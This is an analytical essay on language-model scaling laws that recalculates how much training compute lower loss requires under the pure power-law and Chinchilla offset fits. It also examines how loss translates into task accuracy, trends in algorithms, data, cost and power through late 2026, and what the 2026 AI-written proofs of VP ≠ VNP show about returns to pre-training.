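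They don't conclude that the entropy of text is near zero. None of their runs reached a scale at which the loss levels off, so the measurements show the total loss but not how much of it is constant and how much is still slowly shrinking. The new formula predicts the largest SK-Grid runs far better, which is a reason to prefer it, but its constant, E, is no easier to check.

### How much loss is left

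A corrected exponent is therefore much less certain than its decimal places suggest. The refit gave 0.178 for compute, but an exponent of 0.16 or 0.21 would change the curve by less than 0.01 nats. On other data, changing the formula moved the exponent from 0.16 to 0.10. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, where α is the exponent, so a small percentage error in α causes a much larger one in the compute estimate.

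Claims that models are already close to the minimum loss also depend on E. The only firm limit on E is that it can't exceed the lowest loss anyone has achieved on the same text under the same conditions. With contexts of 512 bytes, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolate an E of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, achieved 0.638, so about 7% of its loss would be reducible. To test how much the estimate matters, they also set E at the best achieved loss. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which has a loss of 0.682, this halves the reducible loss from 0.089 to 0.044. The true E could also be below 0.593, in which case more of the loss would be reducible.

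The critics' observation that total loss falls slowly still holds even though the irreducible loss is poorly known, because it depends on the slope of the loss curve near the data. At the largest Chinchilla budget, the local exponent is between 0.029 and 0.035 under all three laws in the first table.

The trade-off also means that anyone who argues for a steeper exponent must accept a higher E, which leaves less of the loss to reduce. At 9 × 10²³ operations, the law with the smaller exponent predicts the larger improvement from ten times as much compute. The loss falls by a further 0.061 nats under that law, where E is 1.72, but by only 0.036 nats under the law with the steeper exponent, where E is 1.92.

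## The compute bill recalculated with the corrected fit

Under a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05, halving a language model's loss takes about a million times as much training compute. Under the Chinchilla law, no amount of compute can halve the loss, but halving the reducible part takes only 49 to 88 times as much. Most of the difference between these figures comes from halving the reducible loss rather than the total loss. The Chinchilla law's larger exponent doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach any given loss.

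### Starting point and method

Calculating a compute multiplier requires a scaling law, a starting point and a target. Chinchilla is a convenient starting point, with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion training tokens and a budget of about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. With unrounded constants, the original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues gives it a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 0.085 come from its limited size and 0.142 from its limited training data. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 1.97 nats, with 0.081 from size and 0.075 from data. The reducible loss is 0.227 nats (11.8% of the total) in the original fit and 0.157 nats (7.9%) in the refit.

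With L for the present loss and L′ for the target, the multiplier under the pure law is

M = (L/L′)^(1/0.05) = (L/L′)^20.

Under an offset law it is

M = ((L − E)/(L′ − E))^(1/γ),

where γ is the exponent for compute. Pearce and Song give 0.155 for the original constants and 0.178 for the refit, so 1/γ is 6.46 or 5.61.

As a simplification, the second formula assumes that parameters and tokens grow at the compute-optimal rates under each fit after Chinchilla, so that both parts of the reducible loss shrink by the same factor. Chinchilla is almost exactly compute-optimal under the refit. Under the original constants it is too large for its budget, and a model with 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens would reach a slightly lower loss with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 40 billion parameters for Gopher's nearly identical compute budget. Starting from the better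 model would lower the original fit's multipliers by about a tenth, for example from 88 to 80.

Growing only the model or only the training text is far less effective. Under the refit, a 5% cut in Chinchilla's loss means removing 0.099 nats. That is more than the reducible loss due to either limited parameters or limited text, so neither unlimited parameters nor unlimited text would be enough alone. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a smaller model costs less to run, which gives developers a reason to depart from the optimum. But a smaller model trained for longer needs more training compute to reach the same loss.

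### Three targets

Halving the total loss takes 2^20, or 1,048,576, times the compute under the pure law. This multiplier is sensitive to the exponent and would be about 190,000 with 0.057, the value that Kaplan and colleagues got from their raw results. Under the offset laws, half of Chinchilla's loss is 0.96 or 0.99 nats, far below the irreducible loss E of 1.69 or 1.82, so no amount of compute can halve the loss. Unlimited compute could cut it by at most 11.8% or 7.9%, the reducible share.

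A 5% cut in total loss is possible under all three laws. The pure law gives (1/0.95)^20, or 2.8, from any starting point. Under the original Chinchilla constants, the cut is 0.096 nats, which leaves 0.131 of the 0.227 nats of reducible loss:

M = (0.2274/0.1314)^6.46 = 1.73^6.46 ≈ 35.

Under the refit it leaves only 0.058 of the 0.157:

M = (0.1567/0.0580)^5.61 = 2.70^5.61 ≈ 264.

This means a model with about 350 billion parameters trained on 9.6 trillion tokens under the original fit, and one with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens under the refit.

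Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute, whatever the starting point. This factor is 88 under the original fit, 49 under the refit and 64 with the exponent of 1/6 from *Neural Scaling Universality*. Ten times as much compute removes 30% of the reducible loss under the original fit, 34% under the refit and 32% with the exponent of 1/6.

The table gives the compute multipliers for these targets and for cutting the reducible loss to a tenth. Under the pure law, E is zero, so total and reducible loss are the same.

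| Target | Pure power law (0.05) | Original Chinchilla fit (0.155) | Refit (0.178) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the total loss | 1,048,576 | impossible | impossible |
| Cut the total loss by 5% | 2.8 | 35 | 264 |
| Halve the reducible loss | 1,048,576 | 88 | 49 |
| Cut the reducible loss to a tenth | 10²⁰ | 2.9 million | 410,000 |

Cutting total loss by 5% takes seven to eight times as much compute under the refit as under the original fit, even though the refit has a steeper exponent. The exponent alone would have lowered the compute multiplier from 35 to 22. But the refit's E is also higher, so the same 5% cut must remove 63% of the remaining reducible loss instead of 42%, which raises the multiplier from 22 to 264. Halving the reducible loss takes less compute under the refit, because E does not affect that calculation and the exponent is steeper.

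### The cost of a given loss

The multipliers of 49 and 88 look like good news next to a million, but they don't mean that training has become cheaper.

Within the range of the experiments, the choice of exponent doesn't change the compute needed for the full improvement in loss. The nine fixed budgets of the Chinchilla study span a factor of 500 in compute, and over that span the loss under the refitted offset law falls as far as a straight line with an exponent of 0.050 would. The two curves differ by up to 0.08 nats between the endpoints, but on either one the full improvement takes 500 times the compute.

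Beyond the fitted range, the offset law requires more compute than the straight line to reach any given loss. The straight line reaches 1.97 nats, the refit's value for Chinchilla, at about 3 × 10²² operations. The offset law reaches it at 5.9 × 10²³, about 19 times as much. At Chinchilla's budget the line predicts a loss of 1.70, which is below the refit's irreducible loss E, so a developer who planned with the line would have expected a much better model from that much compute.

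The gap widens as the target gets lower. The next table gives the compute multipliers for further cuts in Chinchilla's total loss.

| Cut in total loss | Pure power law (0.05) | Original Chinchilla fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 35 | 264 |
| 7% | 4.3 | 320 | 160,000 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 170,000 | impossible |

In every row, the offset laws require more compute for the same improvement. Their estimates also differ more from each other further down the table, although both laws came from the same set of experiments. Since E is poorly known, the lower rows aren't usable as forecasts. But any offset law that matches the bend in the measured losses will give a higher compute estimate than a straight line extended past those losses.

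With the offset law, halving Chinchilla's reducible loss takes 49 times the compute under the refit and 88 times under the original constants. The refit figure is lower only because the halving is a smaller change in loss, from 1.97 to 1.90 nats rather than from 1.92 to 1.81. The pure law, which has no offset, gives 2.2 times the compute for the refit's step and 3.4 times for the original one. Adding the offset therefore raises the estimated compute more than twentyfold in both cases.

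The million-fold increase also has a smaller effect under the offset laws. It lowers the total loss by only 10% or 7%, compared with half under the pure law, even though it removes 88% to 91% of Chinchilla's reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove.

### Repeated halvings

A large company can afford to halve the reducible loss once. This takes 64 times Chinchilla's compute, or about twice Ord's figure for GPT-4. *Neural Scaling Universality* offers a simple explanation for the factor of 64. Its theory attributes half of a compute-optimal model's reducible loss to limited training, a third to limited width and a sixth to limited depth. The training part shrinks with the cube root of the number of tokens, so halving it takes eight times the tokens. Halving the other two parts takes twice the width and twice the depth. The parameter count is proportional to the depth and to the square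 of the width, so it also rises eightfold. Together, the two eightfold increases multiply the compute by 64.

The next table applies this recipe to Chinchilla three times, starting from the refit's loss.

| Halvings | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Compute multiplier | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
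| 1 | 560 billion | 11 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 64 | 0.078 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 4.5 trillion | 90 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 4,096 | 0.039 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 36 trillion | 720 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 262,144 | 0.020 | 1.84 |

Halving the reducible loss three times, to an eighth of its starting value, takes about 260,000 times the compute with an exponent of 1/6, about 116,000 times with the refit's exponent and about 680,000 times with the original one. These are the figures for the target that favours scaling most, and even so the third halving lowers the total loss by only about 1%.

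The growth rates that Ord cites in his essay for Forethought convert these factors into time. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the 64-fold increase needed for one halving takes three years, and three halvings take nine. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed to a third each year, one halving takes about 20 months and three take five years.

Text may be a bigger obstacle than compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best split between parameters and tokens scaled in much the same way on web pages and on code, and concluded that their results don't depend on the dataset as long as training doesn't repeat it. Chinchilla's own training broke this condition slightly, with 1.24 passes through its main web collection and 3.4 through Wikipedia. A developer who could not find 720 trillion tokens of useful text would have to repeat text far more often, and the Chinchilla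 formula has no term for the value of repeated tokens. Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the loss depends on the number of training steps, and that reusing text may work once a collection is large and varied enough. They present this as a consequence of their theory and don't test it at anything near this scale.

### Which target each side has in mind

Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute under the refit, and using the original exponent instead changes that figure by a factor of less than two. The choice of target matters far more. Under the refit, a 5% cut in total loss takes 264 times the compute, and no amount of compute can halve the total loss. People who agree on every constant can therefore still disagree about whether scaling is practical if they have different targets in mind.

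Coveney and Succi want models that are reliable enough for science. Their figure of 10²⁰ times the computation is for a tenfold cut in total loss, which scaling laws with an irreducible loss term rule out. A fairer target is a tenfold cut in the reducible loss, which takes between 410,000 and 2.9 million times Chinchilla's compute, or exactly a million times with an exponent of 1/6. This is about 14 orders of magnitude less than 10²⁰ but still out of reach for any company in the near future. If reliable science did need the reducible loss to fall that far, Coveney and Succi's conclusion would still hold with the corrected exponent.

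They don't show that it does. Their main example of diminishing returns is GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model that cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. They say it was better at writing and at expressing empathy, but not substantially better at mathematics or science. This example concerns abilities rather than loss, so it is closer to what they care about than any loss curve is, but a model's price per use is weak evidence of its training compute.

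Succi and colleagues use the example of halving the total loss, which is impossible for a model like Chinchilla once they accept an offset. A fixed percentage cut in total loss would suit their argument best. With an exponent of 0.1 and no offset, a 5% cut takes only 1.7 times the compute, while the Chinchilla laws give 35 or 264 times. They treat the offset as an objection to answer, but on this target it makes their case much stronger than the one they published. However, they lack a reason to care about a percentage of the total loss, since about nine-tenths of it is unpredictability that no model could remove.

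Ord is less clear about which loss he means. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described the loss as a measure of how much a model is "still failing to understand about English text", and said that each halving of what remains takes a million times the compute. His description fits the reducible loss, but the million-fold figure applies to the total loss. Under the Chinchilla laws, halving the reducible loss takes 49 to 88 times the compute. He expected that a second million-fold halving might be possible and that a third would probably be "game over". With an exponent of 1/6, halving the reducible loss twice takes about 4,000 times the compute.

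Ord also said in the interview that the error score may not be what fundamentally matters. He gave the example of the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which each took about 70 times the compute. He said users felt a large improvement both times, although the loss didn't change much. Under the pure law, 70 times the compute lowers the total loss by 19%. Under the Chinchilla laws, it removes 48% to 53% of the reducible loss, so each step roughly halved it. This is approximate, because GPT-3 was far from compute-optimal and better methods also contributed to the later models. Still, it suggests that people notice when the reducible loss halves. We can't tell whether they would notice a 4% change in total loss without knowing where the floor is.

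A company's target is revenue rather than either kind of loss. Ord suggested asking what happens to revenue when training compute grows tenfold. If revenue grows only fivefold each time, he argued, companies may eventually be unable to fund the next model. Revenue growth can't be calculated from an exponent for loss alone, since two companies with identical loss curves could earn very different amounts from the same improvement.

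## What larger compute budgets had bought by December 2026

A lower loss is worth the added compute only if the model gets better at something people want. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how task performance changes with loss, and by late 2026 there was also a record of how much compute companies had bought and what their models could do.

### From loss to task accuracy

Researchers usually predict task performance in two steps, fitting loss against compute and then accuracy against loss. The second step often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), accuracy improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other 28, accuracy got worse, changed direction, jumped, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Some of this irregularity came from the measurements.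 For example, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend among models with similar losses but did show one over a wider range of losses.

The choice of text for measuring the loss matters too. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the web collection RedPajama looked better than models trained on C4, another web collection, when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It reports that the training data largely determine how loss on one text carries over to loss on another, while model size, context length and optimizer settings have little or no effect. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a related finding, that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as their training data are the same. This is compatible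 with the irregular tasks, because two models with equal losses can be equally accurate even if nobody can predict how accurate a model with a lower loss will be.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, isolated the step from loss to accuracy by using each model's true future loss as the input to a standard S-shaped curve. The curve's accuracy predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points over 66 tasks. Its error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. A small neural network given the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens, along with its earlier accuracies, was off by 1.99 points. A version given only the average probability did worse on eight of ten standard benchmarks than a version given no information about loss. Averaging therefore seems to discard most of what is useful for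 prediction, which would make sense if a few tokens decide whether an answer is right.

Researchers at Apple left the loss out altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the accuracy Q on each of 12 benchmarks directly to compute:

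−ln Q = A/C^α.

They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest, on a set of school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points. The predictions were accurate, but the increase in compute was small, since halving the reducible loss takes about 64 times the compute. They also excluded models that scored less than five points above chance, so the formula can't predict when a model will start to learn a task.

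The formula has no irreducible term because accuracy can in principle reach 100%, except on questions with wrong or ambiguous answer keys. When Q is near 1, −ln Q is almost equal to the error rate, so the error falls towards zero as a pure power law. A pure power law is wrong for the loss on text but reasonable for tasks with right answers. Exponents of this kind could therefore provide the evidence on scientific tasks that Coveney and Succi lacked.

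### Small errors over long tasks

A small gain in accuracy can matter a lot if a task has many steps. In Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the starting point is a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. It completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore

H = ln s / ln p.

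A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Raising the accuracy to 99.5% doubles this to 138 steps. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete, even though it barely raises the score on a test of single steps.

The formula is less encouraging when a task needs high reliability. A model with a step accuracy of 99.9% has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, but it can complete only about 10 steps with 99% reliability. Science that depends on long chains of unchecked steps would need far lower error rates than the usual 50% threshold suggests.

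Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, with no sign of diminishing returns, though each family had at most four sizes. But the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have taken 69 steps to fall that far.

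The assumption of constant accuracy fails because models make more mistakes once their earlier mistakes are in the context. Sinha and colleagues showed this by inserting wrong totals into the history, which lowered accuracy on later steps. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason before answering were not affected. Small gains can still compound, but reasoning increased task length much more than model size did, so the largest gains in this experiment did not come from pre-training. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out four steps in one reply, while R1, a reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

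### Better algorithms and better data

The same compute budget also achieves more as methods improve. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed for the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold, or nearly threefold a year.

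In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced that progress. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Relative to the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, the combined gain was a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate effects.

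They then compared how the designs scale, using transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, they found these exponents for compute:

| Design | Exponent for C, reducible loss | Compute multiplier to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 |
| Transformer without most later improvements | 0.089 | 2,400 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 |

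With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Ord claims that better algorithms leave the exponent unchanged. This is nearly true of the improvements made since 2017, but the transformer seems to have raised the exponent.

The total gain, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, is a factor of 3,360. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better split between parameters and tokens for another 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes, both of which give larger gains at larger scale. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from growing compute, which increased the gains from a few inventions.

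Gundlach and colleagues varied E from 1.6 to 2.2 and found only modest changes in the exponents and in the total gain. The changes were probably small because all the designs share one E and small models have losses far above it. In their fit, the modern transformer's loss at 10¹⁶ operations is about 4.7 nats, and more than half of that is reducible.

The difference between the exponents matters far more. Changing it by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ operations, moves the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects to the "heroic" length of the extrapolation, about five orders of magnitude in compute. He was criticizing an earlier version of the paper, which gave a gain of more than 20,000 at 10²³ operations. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that few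 people have studied how to tune LSTMs at scale, so better settings could narrow the gap. I would not rely on the figure of 3,360, but the finding that gains depend on scale has better support, because the advantage grew from 7.9 to 29 within the measured range.

Better data may have mattered more than better models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score twelvefold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, much less than the product of the separate reductions. Patel and Han compared benchmark scores because losses on different training collections aren't comparable. A scaling law fitted to one collection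 therefore can't measure progress from better data. Better data could help large models less, because they have enough capacity to learn from poorer text.

Estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms and data together range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold in Ho's survey. His own guess is tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50, but it includes training after pre-training, so it doesn't measure the compute needed to lower the loss.

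### Compute, cost and power

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 850 times Chinchilla's budget. If all of that compute had gone into compute-optimal pre-training, the two Chinchilla fits imply that it would have removed 65% to 70% of Chinchilla's reducible loss but lowered the total loss by only 6% to 8%.

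If compute grows fivefold a year, the 64-fold increase needed to halve the reducible loss takes 2.6 years. The next table shows how better algorithms and data would shorten that time. It assumes that gains measured on benchmarks apply equally to loss, that training cost keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, and that the power needed for training doubles each year, the 2025 rate in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

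| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Years to halve the reducible loss | Increase in training cost | Increase in training power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 25-fold | 6-fold |
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 2.0 | 13-fold | 4-fold |
| 3-fold (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 1.5 | 7-fold | 3-fold |

With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the first row would be 4.6 years instead of 2.6. One halving is affordable under any of these assumptions if the trends last. Two successive halvings without better methods would raise the cost about 650-fold.

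Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.04 gigawatts in November 2026, more than San Diego's average demand. A sixfold increase would take it to about 6 gigawatts, within the 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast for the largest training runs of 2030. A second sixfold increase would take it to 37 gigawatts, more than the roughly 30 gigawatts that all AI data centres together could draw at the end of 2025.

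Growth in training compute may also slow. Part of it came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Another part came from leading companies taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. The computing power of new AI chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew no faster than that, halving the reducible loss would take 4.5 years. Epoch AI notes that speeding up chip production would be difficult when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

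*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) provides a useful way to define "sustainable" scaling. The energy for a training run is its compute divided by the operations that the hardware and software perform per joule. On a fixed energy budget, compute can therefore grow only as fast as efficiency improves. Epoch AI estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, and at that rate a 64-fold increase would take more than 12 years. If better algorithms and data also made training three times as efficient each year, the same increase would take about three years.

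If many past savings came from growing budgets, a developer that stopped increasing compute would probably not keep getting a factor of three. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats it as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future. Ho's essay offers some contrary evidence, that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

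Companies are nevertheless planning for much larger budgets. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate of $17 billion per quarter. But revenue had grown twelvefold from $1.4 billion a year earlier, compared with a 3.5-fold rise in training cost, which is the comparison Ord proposed. This comparison doesn't establish that lower loss produced the revenue, and growth had slowed by the third quarter, when the company made an operating loss. The commitments also cover more than training, because the same kinds of chips serve customers.

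### The 2025 forecast and the proofs of 2026

In 2025 Coveney and Succi judged that making language models reliable enough for science was intractable. In November 2026 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same terms as the determinant but no minus signs. Computing the determinant of a large matrix takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications, and the proofs show that computing the permanent does not. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

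A proof fails if one essential step is wrong, so this is a demanding test of reliability. It refutes the forecast for mathematics, at least as a claim about systems built on language models. AI use in ordinary research was also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

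The proofs are much weaker evidence about the returns to pre-training. Lean allows a system to be reliable even when its model is not. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and Lean rejects the rest, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct proof. The finished proof doesn't show the compute used on failed attempts. Krajewski and colleagues found that the success rate on programming problems rises predictably with the number of attempts, and rises faster for models with more training compute. Pre-training and repeated attempts therefore reinforce each other, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

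Reinforcement learning also contributed a lot to the recent gains. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. The difference is a rough guide to what reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added, though reasoning models also start from pre-trained ones.

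Sinha and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that the length of software tasks the best models could complete was doubling every seven months. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, each doubling would take 64 times the compute. But training compute grows only about 2.6-fold in seven months, or fivefold if a threefold yearly gain from better methods is included. Either errors on these tasks fall much faster than the reducible loss, or most of the improvement came from something other than pre-training, and probably both are true.

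According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI helping Anthropic's researchers and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

Coveney and Succi were writing about science in general, and much of science has no equivalent of Lean. A predicted drug effect has to be tested in a trial, and a long simulation may have no exact solution to compare it with. When checking an answer takes almost as much work as producing it, repeated attempts are a poor substitute for a low error rate. The 2026 proofs therefore leave the forecast largely untested.
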